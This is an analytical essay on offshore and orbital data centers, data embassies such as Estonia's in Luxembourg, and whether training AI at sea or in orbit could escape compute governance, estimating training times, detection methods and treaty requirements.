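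If the operator doesn't own the relay satellites, their owner becomes a new intermediary. LaRivee and Petit (2026), in *In space, everyone can hear you stream*, worry that orbit could become "a tax haven for data". They imagine a company backed by Gulf investors that routes data through both Starlink and a Chinese network under a private contract. SpaceX, which owns Starlink, must obey American law, and the company running the Chinese network must obey Chinese law. Either government could order the company under its jurisdiction to drop the traffic, but the operator could keep using the other network unless both governments acted.

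### Permission to serve a market

A foreign satellite also needs a country's permission before it can communicate directly with dishes there. Since 1997 the United States has presumed that it should admit satellites licensed by World Trade Organization (WTO) members for services covered by US trade commitments. For other satellites or services, the applicant must show that American companies have effective opportunities to compete in the relevant foreign markets. The FCC can also consider national security, law enforcement and foreign policy.

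American officials now say other governments are treating American companies unfairly. In March 2026 the FCC asked for comments on whether its presumption still made sense. Its examples of unfair treatment included Brazil, which charges foreign operators higher annual fees, and the proposed EU Space Act, which would place extra requirements on non-European companies. The EU could waive some of these requirements if it found American rules equivalent to its own.

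The dispute escalated in October, when the American ambassador to the EU threatened "devastating" retaliation against European companies, according to Meduza's *US threatens Europe with ‘devastating’ retaliation if EU restricts SpaceX’s access* (2026). Neenan's *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing* (2026) reported that on 24 November the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, announced a December vote on a proposal to subject foreign satellite companies to the same kinds of restrictions that their home countries impose on American ones. American officials also challenged the Space Act's reach beyond Europe, according to Faleti's *US Sends Team to Challenge Proposed EU Space Act Over Extraterritorial Reach* (2026). The vote had not yet taken place when SatNews published *FCC Moves to Mirror Foreign Satellite Rules Ahead of December Vote* (2026) on 28 November.

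Even if the commissioners approve the proposal, they will only be asking for public comments, and new restrictions would need a further decision. The idea is at least as old as the 1921 cable law, which lets the president withhold a landing license to win rights for American cables abroad.

Reciprocity would do little about data havens, because it depends on how a country treats American competitors, not on what its satellites compute. If a small state had no satellite rules, the FCC would have no restrictions to match. To exclude a haven's satellites, the FCC would have to cite security or law enforcement concerns.

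An orbital data center can also easily avoid market-access rules, since its customers don't need dishes. China's orbital computing cloud, run by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, connects satellites to ground stations and data centers on land, according to the Lowy Institute's *The cloud is moving into orbit*. It has completed hundreds of jobs for more than 100 users. A German customer could reach a similar service through the ordinary internet and a ground station in Chile. If Germany refused the satellites permission to serve German dishes, that customer would not be affected.

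### Cutting off payments

Antigua's online casinos were beyond the reach of American police, so in October 2006 Congress passed a law to restrict payments to them. It barred gambling businesses from accepting card payments, bank transfers or checks for unlawful online bets, and required regulators to write rules making banks and payment companies block such payments.

The law quickly drove publicly traded companies out of the American market. PartyGaming, a poker company based in Gibraltar and listed in London, had earned more than three-quarters of its revenue from the United States. Its shares fell 58% in one day, and it stopped taking American players' money. In January 2007 American authorities arrested the two founders of Neteller, an Isle of Man payment company that many gamblers used, and the company left the American market too.

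Privately owned rivals such as PokerStars stayed and took over much of the business, so the payment law changed who ran online poker more than it stopped people playing. In criminal charges brought in 2011, prosecutors alleged that these companies had disguised gamblers' payments as purchases of items such as jewelry and golf balls, and had arranged a $10 million investment in a small Utah bank so that it would process payments. The largest sites closed to Americans only after these charges, four and a half years after the law.

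WikiLeaks lost its payment links without any law or court order. In December 2010, after it began publishing American diplomatic cables, Visa, MasterCard, PayPal, Western Union and Bank of America stopped handling donations to it. American politicians had been pressing companies to cut ties with it. WikiLeaks said the blockade had destroyed 95% of its revenue and that donations had fallen from over €100,000 a month in 2010 to between €6,000 and €7,000 a month in 2011. Those figures probably overstate the blockade's effect, because donations had surged with the publicity in 2010 and some of the decline would have come anyway. WikiLeaks suspended publishing in October 2011 to raise money.

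The Icelandic company Valitor, which processed Visa payments, cut off DataCell, the firm collecting donations for WikiLeaks. In April 2013 Iceland's supreme court upheld an order to restore the service, with a penalty of 800,000 krónur (about $6,800) for each day Valitor refused. The case shows that an intermediary's home state can force it to keep serving a customer as well as to drop one.

Bitcoin now offers an easier substitute, as CyberBunker's customers showed. It works well for people who want anonymity, but a hospital or manufacturer would struggle to explain to its auditors why it paid for computing that way. Exchanges that turn bitcoin into ordinary money are also intermediaries, and most large ones must now identify their customers.

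### Satellite internet where it is banned

Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, operates in several countries that have not licensed it, most notably Iran. Smugglers bring in the dishes, and estimates of the number in Iran in 2025 ranged from tens of thousands to about 100,000. Iran complained to the ITU, whose Radio Regulations Board agreed that nobody may transmit from a country's territory without its permission. The board asked the United States and Norway, which had filed for the system, to have the dishes disabled. It had no power to fine anyone, and the dishes kept working. The United States had eased its sanctions in 2022 to allow Iranians more communications services.

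Refusing to license a satellite service does little if the operator has no assets in the country and has its home government's support. Iran had to act against users and signals instead. In 2025 it made using Starlink punishable by prison, and it has jammed the signals during internet shutdowns. The ban has not ended the service, but it does restrict access, since most Iranians still have no dish.

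The result was different in Myanmar, where criminal gangs used unlicensed Starlink dishes in compounds from which they defrauded people abroad. In October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 dishes near suspected scam centers. Members of the US Congress had been investigating the company's role. SpaceX could disconnect users in both countries, but the US government wanted it to do so only in Myanmar.

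A data haven might get the same protection that Starlink has in Iran, but only if a powerful state wanted its service to continue. Its customers would be harder to catch than Starlink's, because they would not need an illegal dish on the roof.

### Many customers or one finished model

For a service with many paying customers, the hardest links to replace are payments and the customers' own internet connections. Both are in the customers' countries, so the operator cannot move them. Germany could order German banks to stop payments to the Atlantic platform, and order internet providers to block it. Some Germans would use bitcoin and software that disguises their connection, but most businesses would find another provider. The operator would not win them back by landing its cable in Morocco or adding a ground station in Chile.

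An operator that trains one AI model and returns it to a single owner needs much less. The owner can pay for the computers in advance, and may be the same company as the operator. Training data can go aboard before the ship sails or the satellite launches, although training across several sites would need fast links between them. The finished model has to travel only once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes:

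| Link | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| HavenCo's satellite link, 128 kilobits per second | About 4 years |
| Ship's satellite upload, 20 megabits per second | About 9 days |
| Cable or radio link, 1 gigabit per second | About 4½ hours |
| Laser to the ground, 200 gigabits per second | About 80 seconds |

These times assume an uninterrupted connection at full speed. A single satellite using the gigabit radio link would need about 33 passes of eight minutes each over one ground station. Lasers can already send data much faster. In 2023 a small NASA satellite used one to send more than 3 terabytes to a telescope in California during one pass.

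At sea, the crew could also copy the model onto a drive and carry it ashore, so cutting the cable would achieve little. The hardest things to replace would be spare chips, a port for repairs and, for a large barge without its own power source, fuel. In orbit, nobody can deliver fuel or spares to most satellites anyway, and the operator can buy launch and insurance before training starts. The operator would still need a way to command the satellite and at least one ground station to receive the model, but a single cooperative country could provide both.

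## Data embassies and immunity for a state's servers abroad

A data embassy is a state's own servers on another state's territory, protected by an agreement between the two. The host can promise by treaty that its police will not enter the server room. Unlike a data haven, a data embassy has the host's consent, and its owner is a state that continues to apply its own law to the data.

Estonia set up the first data embassy. In 2007, cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites, and the government later decided to keep copies of its most important records abroad. On 20 June 2017, the prime ministers of Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement to host those copies in a data center provided by Luxembourg's government.

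### What Luxembourg promised Estonia

The bill approving the agreement, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), contains all ten articles. Under Article 3 the premises are "inviolable", so Luxembourg may not search them or seize anything in them, even to satisfy a court judgment. No official, judge, soldier or police officer may enter unless Estonia's authorized representative approves. Luxembourg may presume approval only in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate action.

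Article 4 requires Luxembourg to protect the premises against intrusion and damage to the same standard as its own. In its explanatory memorandum, the government promises that the building will meet NATO standards of physical security. Article 5 gives Estonia's equipment and software licenses "immunity from every form of legal process", so Estonia's creditors could not have a court seize the servers.

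Article 6 of Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg treats everything Estonia stores at the Luxembourg site as Estonian state archives, which Luxembourg may not search or seize. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them. If a disaster interrupts the network, the site gets the same priority as a diplomatic mission.

In return, Article 7 forbids Estonia from using the premises in a way that conflicts with the agreement's purpose or with international law. Three arbitrators settle any dispute that the two governments can't resolve themselves. Either government can end the agreement with 24 months' notice.

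Even then, Luxembourg may hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's representative. If Luxembourg can't tell who that is, it must guard them as it would its own archives until a legal representative appears. This would matter if a foreign power occupied Estonia and installed a rival government. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940, but the United States never recognized the annexation and kept dealing with the prewar republic's diplomats.

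### Why the Vienna Convention was not enough

The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations keeps police out of embassies and protects an embassy's archives wherever they are. But it was written for diplomatic missions, whose staff represent their country, negotiate and report home, and an unstaffed room of servers does none of this. The archives it protects are also the mission's own, whereas a land register belongs to a ministry in Tallinn. Estonia could have argued for a broader reading, but its most important records would have been at risk if that argument failed. The two governments wrote in the agreement's preamble that the convention was "not sufficient" for hosting data.

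In one respect, their agreement protects the servers less than the convention protects an embassy. Under the convention, firefighters need the ambassador's permission to enter, even during a fire. The agreement presumes consent, which is closer to the weaker protection a separate treaty gives consulates.

Estonia's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, told Euronews (2019) that under the agreement "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". Luxembourg's memorandum contradicts the claim about territory. According to the memorandum, the site is not legally an embassy, the Vienna Convention does not apply to it, and nobody who works there has immunity. Even a real embassy remains the host's territory. Luxembourg therefore keeps its jurisdiction to make law for the site, and Article 8 of the agreement uses Luxembourg law to fill gaps. It has given up most of its jurisdiction to enforce that law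 inside one room. If an Estonian technician committed a crime there, the police could arrest the technician outside the room.

The agreement also binds only the two states that signed it, so it would not stop a court in a third country from ordering one of Estonia's suppliers to hand over any data it could access.

### Laws and agreements since 2017

Later arrangements use the same name for several different kinds of protection, and some of them are only plans:

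| Arrangement | Whose data it covers | Main protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monaco and Luxembourg, 2021 | Monaco's government | Inviolable premises and data | Approved by Luxembourg's parliament in November 2022 |
| Bahrain's cloud law, 2018 | Companies and public bodies from designated countries | Home country's jurisdiction over the data | In force |
| Saudi Arabia's Global AI Hub Law, 2025 | Governments, operators and private customers | Varies by type of hub | Draft |
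| India and the United Arab Emirates, 2026 | Not settled | Not settled | Agreed only to explore the idea |

Monaco's data embassy in Luxembourg closely follows Estonia's. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter or search the premises, which are for Monaco's exclusive use, according to DLA Piper's *New Monaco data embassy in Luxembourg* (2022). Monaco covers about two square kilometers, so it can't keep a backup far from the original within its own borders.

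The English version of Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Ministry of Legal Affairs, 2018) puts a foreign customer's content under the "exclusive jurisdiction" of the courts and authorities of the customer's home country, but has no rule about who may enter a building. The customer can be a private company, and its content includes any "computational results" it gets from the service, which should cover a trained AI model.

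If an Italian court orders a cloud provider in Bahrain to disclose an Italian company's files, the provider must tell Bahrain's attorney general and supply a copy of the order. Once the order is final, Bahraini authorities must enforce it if Italy asks. This arrangement is almost the reverse of what HavenCo tried to sell, because it helps the customer's own government reach the data.

The law applies only to countries and data centers that Bahrain's cabinet has designated. In March 2020 it was still not fully effective because the cabinet had designated none, according to Al Tamimi's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. Bahrain added Switzerland in 2022. It added Italy in January 2025 (Information & eGovernment Authority, *Italian Republic Granted Sovereignty Over Data in Bahrain-based Cloud Computing Centers*, 2025). The authority announced similar grants to Cyprus in January 2026 and to Bermuda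 a week later. The cabinet can remove a country, but the law's protection then continues for 120 days. Bahrain's finance minister said in January 2026 that no other country had such a law (Arab News, *Bahrain still the only country with a 'Data Embassy' law*, 2026).

Saudi Arabia published its draft in April 2025. It would create three types of hub, each of which could be a whole data center or a separate part of one:

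- A private hub would hold a foreign government's data for that government's sole use. A treaty would set the immunities of its premises, data and staff, whereas Estonia's agreement gives staff none.
- An extended hub would let an approved operator host data under the foreign country's law. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds it unclear whether the operator would share the immunities of a private hub.
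- A virtual hub would work much like Bahrain's system, with a Saudi-incorporated provider and the law of the customer's home country.

The Saudi government would keep more control than Luxembourg did. It could "take action" against a virtual hub if it reasonably considered that the hosting might harm the kingdom or any other state, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. The cabinet could also end any arrangement to protect national security or if diplomatic relations broke down. The consultation closed in May 2025, and the law was still a draft in August 2026. That month, Nighat (2026) described Bahrain and Saudi Arabia as "sovereignty-sellers" in *Data embassies*.

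### From storing records to running AI

Estonia wanted a safe copy of its records, but the newer proposals are also meant for countries that can't build enough computing at home. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes that such countries run AI in data embassies under their own law. Its nonbinding framework recommends independent audits and AI safety evaluations suited to the sensitivity of the work.

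In January 2026 the Abu Dhabi company G42 was pitching "digital embassies" in its data centers to foreign governments, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). Middle East AI News' *G42 introduces framework for cross-border sovereign AI* reported that the company had already been promoting the idea for more than a year. The plan would combine G42's AI cloud with agreements between the governments involved.

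Also in January 2026, India and the Emirates agreed to explore digital embassies, though India's foreign secretary said the two countries might still have to work out a regulatory framework for them (The Mainstream's *India, UAE to explore possibility of establishing ‘Digital Embassies’*). Their wider partnership aims for 8 exaflops of computing and 2 gigawatts of data centers, according to Enterprise's *How it works*. About 8,000 H200 chips could supply 8 exaflops on 16-bit numbers, while 2 gigawatts could power more than a million H200s. No state appears to have published a treaty that gives Estonian-style inviolability to a large AI training site.

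### A private company behind a state's immunity

If Estonia let a private AI company put its own servers in the Luxembourg room, Article 5 would not protect them, because it covers only equipment that Estonia owns. But Article 3 protects the whole room, so Luxembourg's police still couldn't go in to get them. If Estonia bought the servers and stored the company's data itself, the data would seem to count as Estonian archives too. Luxembourg's best argument would be that the agreement was not meant for this, and it would have to take that up with Estonia and then with arbitrators.

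Embassies have sheltered private people in a similar way. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, spent almost seven years in Ecuador's embassy in London while British police waited to arrest him. They did not enter until Ecuador invited them in April 2019. Immunity belongs to the state, not its guest, so a company in a data embassy would depend on the government that let it in, much as HavenCo depended on the Bates family.

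Luxembourg would have to give Estonia 24 months' notice to end their data embassy agreement, though it could argue that a serious breach entitled it to suspend the agreement sooner. A host can usually end an ordinary embassy's protection much faster. In April 1984, a gunman inside the Libyan embassy in London killed a police officer. Britain broke off relations, and police searched the building within two weeks, after its occupants had left.

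Outside the room, Luxembourg or any other state with jurisdiction over the company could still order it to produce its data or stop its work. Lawyers at Baker Botts advise in Bloomberg Law that a host will want its treaty to limit what the facility may be used for. A clause allowing only the guest government's own work would settle most of these cases in advance.

### An American company running the servers

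Amazon opened data centers in Bahrain in 2019, according to Mogielnicki (2020). If an Italian company rents space there, Bahraini law gives Italy exclusive jurisdiction over the company's files. An American court isn't bound by that law and can order Amazon to produce any data in its possession, custody or control. Bahrain's law sets no penalty for a provider that obeys such an order, so it would give Amazon little reason to resist.

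Nighat argues that even Estonia's data embassy was never fully sovereign, because Microsoft helped make it technically possible and other private firms supported its cloud infrastructure. This criticism treats different kinds of dependence alike. A company that only sold Estonia a server can refuse to repair it, whereas a company that runs the server may be able to copy the data or switch the server off. Estonia owns its equipment in Luxembourg, and if it alone holds the encryption keys, its suppliers cannot hand over readable data. The criticism is stronger against plans to run government systems in a commercial AI cloud.

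War is a more immediate danger than court orders. Amazon said on 2 March 2026 that Iranian drones had directly struck two of its data centers in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Drones disrupted Amazon's Bahrain service again later that month, and the company helped customers move to its servers elsewhere (Arab News, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). Bahrain's law covers only data centers in Bahrain, so customers who moved their files out of the country lost its protection.

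### A host that cuts the power

Inviolability bars the host state from entering a data embassy, but the host can still cut off the electricity from outside. In its agreement with Estonia, Luxembourg promised to provide the premises "in full working condition", so cutting the power would almost certainly break the agreement. But the agreement doesn't guarantee any particular supply, and Estonia's remedy would be arbitration, in which each side has two months just to choose its first arbitrator. According to O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, treaties under the Saudi draft would include a pledge to safeguard connectivity and resources. Such a pledge would make a power cut more clearly unlawful, but no harder to carry out.

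Estonia runs its main systems at home, so it could withstand a power cut at its backup servers in Luxembourg unless the main systems failed too. A government that trained its AI models abroad because it lacked power and chips at home would have no domestic systems to fall back on. A large training site also needs far more electricity than a room of backup servers, and unless it generates its own, the host country can stop the training by cutting off its supply, without inspecting the work.

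### AI training inside an inviolable site

A host state might want to inspect a training run, for example to check whether a guest government was building a model for cyberattacks. From outside the site, it could measure electricity use and heat, and count chip deliveries. That would show roughly how much computing was being done but not what it was for.

What the host could do next depends on which arrangement protected the site:

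| Arrangement | Could the host inspect without the guest's consent? | What else gives a hold |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty like Estonia's | Only in an emergency | The power supply; 24 months' notice |
| Bahrain's law | It could probably enter and count chips, but the model and data are under the guest's jurisdiction | The company running the servers; 120 days' notice |
| Saudi private hub (draft) | Only in an emergency | The power supply; the cabinet's right to end the treaty |
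| Saudi extended hub (draft) | Unclear | The operator; the guest government, which must guarantee that the operator complies |
| Saudi virtual hub (draft) | Probably, if it reasonably suspected harm to any state | The Saudi provider; the customer's home country |

Estonia's agreement limits "emergency" to a fire or similar danger that needs immediate protective measures, so a suspicion about an AI model would hardly qualify. According to O'Connell, the Saudi draft also mentions national emergencies, which leaves more room to stretch the term.

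Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg fits AI training badly. It defines the protected equipment as assets used to store data and information systems, as agreed by the two governments. Luxembourg could argue that racks of AI chips fell outside that definition and had no immunity from legal process, though it still couldn't enter the room to remove them. The finished model would probably count as an archive once Estonia had stored it there.

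The guest government can always let inspectors in. It could also agree to inspections in a separate treaty, and then its immunity from the host would not justify refusing them.

The United States may be able to insist on inspections before a site opens. Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are on list D:4, so advanced AI chips shipped there need an American license, and the Commerce Department could make access for inspectors a condition of the license. Luxembourg is on none of the restricted lists, so a friendly government could usually send chips there without a license. Luxembourg's main safeguard would be its right to agree on the equipment before it arrived.

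## Whether computing beyond jurisdiction could undermine AI compute governance

Compute governance is practical because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and come from only a few manufacturers. But if developers could train models at sea or in orbit, a government might know how many chips a company had bought and still have no control over how the company used them.

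This worry can be stated as an argument with four premises:

1. A developer can put enough computing for dangerous AI at sea or in orbit.
2. The flag state or state of registry will not regulate it.
3. No other state can reach its chips, operator, staff, links or customers.
4. Nobody can detect the project and stop it in time.

Moving computing offshore defeats regulation completely only if all four premises are true, because a state needs only one way to enforce its rules. A partly true premise can still make regulation slower and more expensive.

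### How long a training run would take

Regulators usually measure training by the total number of calculations, or operations, it uses. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but in training it typically manages about 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The 10,000 H100s on Del Complex's fictional barge would together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second:

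10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

Nvidia's current Rubin chip is about four times as fast and uses roughly three times the power. The table assumes the same 40% for every chip and 300 chips on the hypothetical Atlantic platform. It includes 10²⁴ because a proposed treaty would ban training above that level.

| Computers | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
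| One H100 | 79 years | 790 years | 7,900 years |
| Atlantic platform, 300 H100s | 96 days | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| Del Complex's barge, 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| The same barge with 10,000 Rubins | 17 hours | 7 days | 72 days |

A small platform therefore could not undermine a rule that applies from 10²⁶ operations, but in about three months it could do enough computing to break one that applies from 10²⁴.

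In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, though outsiders had assumed until recently that the best models needed far more than 10²⁶ operations. At the speeds in the table, the fictional barge could have trained any of the models below that figure in under ten months.

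Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, concluded that a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

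The disclosure started a debate on the forum LessWrong. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. One proposal, Plan A, would make advances in training methods public, on the theory that every group of chips large enough to exploit them would be monitored. If frontier models need less computing than the plan assumes, unmonitored groups become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that matching it with the latest methods would still take about 10²⁶.

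The operation count also leaves out much of what a newcomer would need. Anthropic's figure covers the training of particular models, not the years of experiments through which the company learned to train them with so few operations. An offshore developer would have to repeat that work, hire people who had done it, or steal the methods.

But the computing needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that it falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that would take the barge 290 days to train now would take 32 days in two years, on the same chips.

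### Fitting the computers on a ship or a satellite

A ship is the easier place to train a model, because its chips can sit side by side and exchange data over ordinary cables, as they do on land. The 30-megawatt floating data center that Seatrium has designed could power more than 20,000 H100s. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million. A rich developer could therefore probably train a model at sea with existing technology, if it could get the chips and keep the ship supplied.

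Training in orbit is much harder. The startup Starcloud trained a language model there in late 2025, but its satellite carried a single H100. Experts disagree about whether training is a sensible early use of orbital computers. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a policy institute at the University of Virginia, predicts that training will come first, because a long job can tolerate delays in communicating with the ground. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, predicts that early orbital data centers will suit running models rather than training them.

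Forethought has the better argument here, because the main difficulty is the speed of the links between satellites. Current laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over long distances. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, and in ordinary training the chips exchange updates of about that size at every step. Each exchange would take 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit link, so in a run of 200,000 steps the exchanges alone would take about a year.

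Developers could reduce this traffic with DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, in which groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before sharing results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the year of data transfer would shrink to about 18 hours. But each group has to hold the whole model, and training a model this large takes about 16 terabytes of memory. One of Starlink's V2 mini satellites generates 27 kilowatts, enough for about 20 H100s with 1.6 terabytes between them. Each group would therefore need ten satellites with very fast links among them. Researchers have also mostly tested such methods on much smaller models.

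Google proposes flying satellites within about a kilometer of each other, where lasers might carry 1 to 2 terabits per second between them. Starcloud wants to dock modules of about 40 megawatts to a central structure. One module could power about 30,000 H100s, all wired together, but nobody has assembled anything like it in orbit.

Forethought doubts that orbital data centers will hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030. Even a small share could matter to regulators, though. Scher and colleagues point out that the risk from chips in general depends on the absolute number that are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. Forethought estimates that a Starship could carry about 3.4 megawatts of computing, so four flights would be enough for 10,000 H100s.

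A haven could also be dangerous without training a model. Its operator could copy or steal a finished model and run it for customers whom other companies refuse, such as people planning cyberattacks. This work suits satellites well because each request is independent. Rules that apply only to large training runs would not cover it. Scher and colleagues accept that once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments also have to control its use, which requires more invasive measures.

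### Lax registries and protective governments

A small state might register a computing ship without asking questions, and the operator needs only one such state, even if most would refuse. But even a lax registry has little reason to anger the United States or China over one ship, and the launching-state rule keeps most small states from registering satellites.

States may also compete by being predictable. LaRivee and Petit suggest that governments with clearer space laws and ways to settle disputes could attract more investment. Such predictability would probably appeal to companies with insurers and ordinary customers, but not to a developer trying to train a forbidden model.

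A major power that protects its own companies is a more realistic concern. President Trump signed orders in August and December 2025 to speed up commercial space projects, partly by cutting environmental reviews. The FCC accepted SpaceX's Starmind application five days after the company filed it, and later granted a license with no known conditions on the computing. China is building its own orbital network, which NSDPI describes as part of a wider military and intelligence strategy. Neither country is likely to let the other inspect its satellites on request.

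The companies in this scenario remain under the jurisdiction of their own governments, which could regulate them but choose not to. An American company that is allowed to train a model in Texas gains no extra freedom from American law by training it in orbit, but it does gain freedom from foreign host countries. If it moved the work from Dublin to a satellite, Ireland could no longer inspect the computers or cut their electricity, and the United States would become the only state with authority over the hardware.

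Governments can also influence these companies. According to the Lowy Institute, SpaceX, Blue Origin, Starcloud and one other American company withdrew from a space summit in France in September 2026, reportedly under pressure from the White House. The US government was defending its industry against European rules, but an administration that wanted limits on training could use the same influence to persuade the companies to accept them.

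### AI laws that follow the developer

An article in the National Law Review argues that AI governance has always depended on physical location, and that computing in orbit exposes this. Searches and inspections do depend on it, but the main AI laws apply to the companies that develop or sell the models.

The EU's AI Act covers any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, even if the provider is established elsewhere or trained the model on a ship. The provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A provider from outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there, and the Commission can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

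The Act is weaker against a developer that never sells its model. Under its introductory text, a model that a company uses only internally may not count as being on the market, as long as the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A company that trained a model in orbit to speed up its own research might therefore have no duties under the Act. The same applies to a model trained in Nevada, so the gap has little to do with orbit.

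California's SB 53 fills some of that gap. It applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and doesn't require the chips to be in California. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state still needs some connection to the developer, but it has one with most leading American labs.

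Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. None is law, but all would let the federal government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator in a company's San Francisco office could ask about a training run in orbit as easily as about one in Ohio.

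AI companies are also discussing limits on the models themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea but noted that the measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Such a limit would apply wherever a lab trained its model, but only to labs that joined and reported honestly.

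A developer with no presence in Europe or the United States could ignore all of these laws, but one that can spend $310 million on chips is seldom beyond every state's reach. It needs money from investors or a bank, and chips from suppliers that follow American export rules. It also could not easily recruit staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, and most of them would presumably like to keep traveling and working elsewhere.

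A wealthy government is the clearest exception, because it can pay for the project itself and protect the staff at home. A government trying to avoid American control would not hire an American company to operate its data center, even though Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operate about half of the data centers outside the United States, measured by investment.

### Detecting a run and stopping it

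AI systems in orbit are hard to inspect, but an operator can switch off its satellites by command, and a government with power over the operator can order it to do so or sanction it. Sharma, a specialist in data privacy and cyber law, wrote in JURIST that such systems "cannot be easily shut down, sanctioned, or inspected", which is right only about inspection.

| | On land | At sea | In orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
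| Finding the computers | Electricity use, deliveries, informants | Satellite images, port records; crews can switch off tracking signals | Radar and telescopes follow the satellites |
| Estimating their number | Power supply and cooling | Generators and fuel deliveries | Area of solar panels and radiators |
| Going inside | The host state's officials | The flag state's officials, or others with its consent | Nobody |
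| Stopping them without the operator | Cut the power or seize the site | Stop supplies, or board with the flag state's consent | Jam or destroy the satellites |

Large-scale computing is hardest to hide in orbit. Powering 10,000 H100s there would take about 66,000 square meters of solar panels, based on Forethought's output figure for Starlink's newest design. An outside observer could measure a satellite's panels and work out the most computing it could do. On land, a data center drawing the same 13 megawatts would be ordinary, and an inspector driving past might not notice it.

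Outside measurements can't distinguish training a model from running a finished one, so a legitimate commercial fleet could switch to a secret training run without looking any different. About 500 satellites the size of a Starlink V2 mini would be enough for 10,000 H100s. If SpaceX ever launches 100,000 computing satellites, that would be 0.5% of the fleet.

A new project would take much longer to prepare than to run, which would give governments time to stop it. A court is unlikely to act within the seven days that 10,000 Rubins would need for 10²⁵ operations, but buying the chips, fitting out a barge and hiring a crew would take months, and a constellation would take longer. During this time, suppliers, insurers and launch companies would all learn about the project, and governments could question or stop them. Governments would get no such warning if an existing fleet changed its use.

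A state without power over the operator would have few good ways to stop a computing run in orbit. Jamming might delay commands and results, but the chips could keep running without contact with the ground, and operators can adapt. According to Forethought, Iran's jamming of Starlink in 2026 blocked more than 80% of data packets until SpaceX reduced the loss to around 10% in some areas. Missiles that destroy satellites cost tens of millions of dollars each, while a satellite costs a few million. Hitting 500 satellites at $20 million a shot would cost $10 billion and scatter debris among other spacecraft. The attack would probably also be an unlawful use of force, unless the state was acting in self-defense or the UN Security Council had authorized it.

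A ship is much easier to stop than a satellite. A navy can follow the ship until it needs fuel or repairs, and the flag state can consent to a boarding at any point. A satellite doesn't need to stop for fuel or repairs, but it also can't flee.

### What an AI treaty would require

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted one of the strictest proposals, a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for training above 10²². Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together. A cluster of that size would need 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

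Very small offshore projects would exceed the limit on chips. Panthalassa's Ocean-3 generates enough power for about two dozen H100s, and a V2 mini satellite could power 20. Under the proposal, inspectors would also have continuing physical access to monitored chips, at least at first. An operator could provide this access on a ship, at some expense, but not on a satellite. Governments that adopted such a rule would have to keep large groups of AI chips out of orbit or accept another form of verification there.

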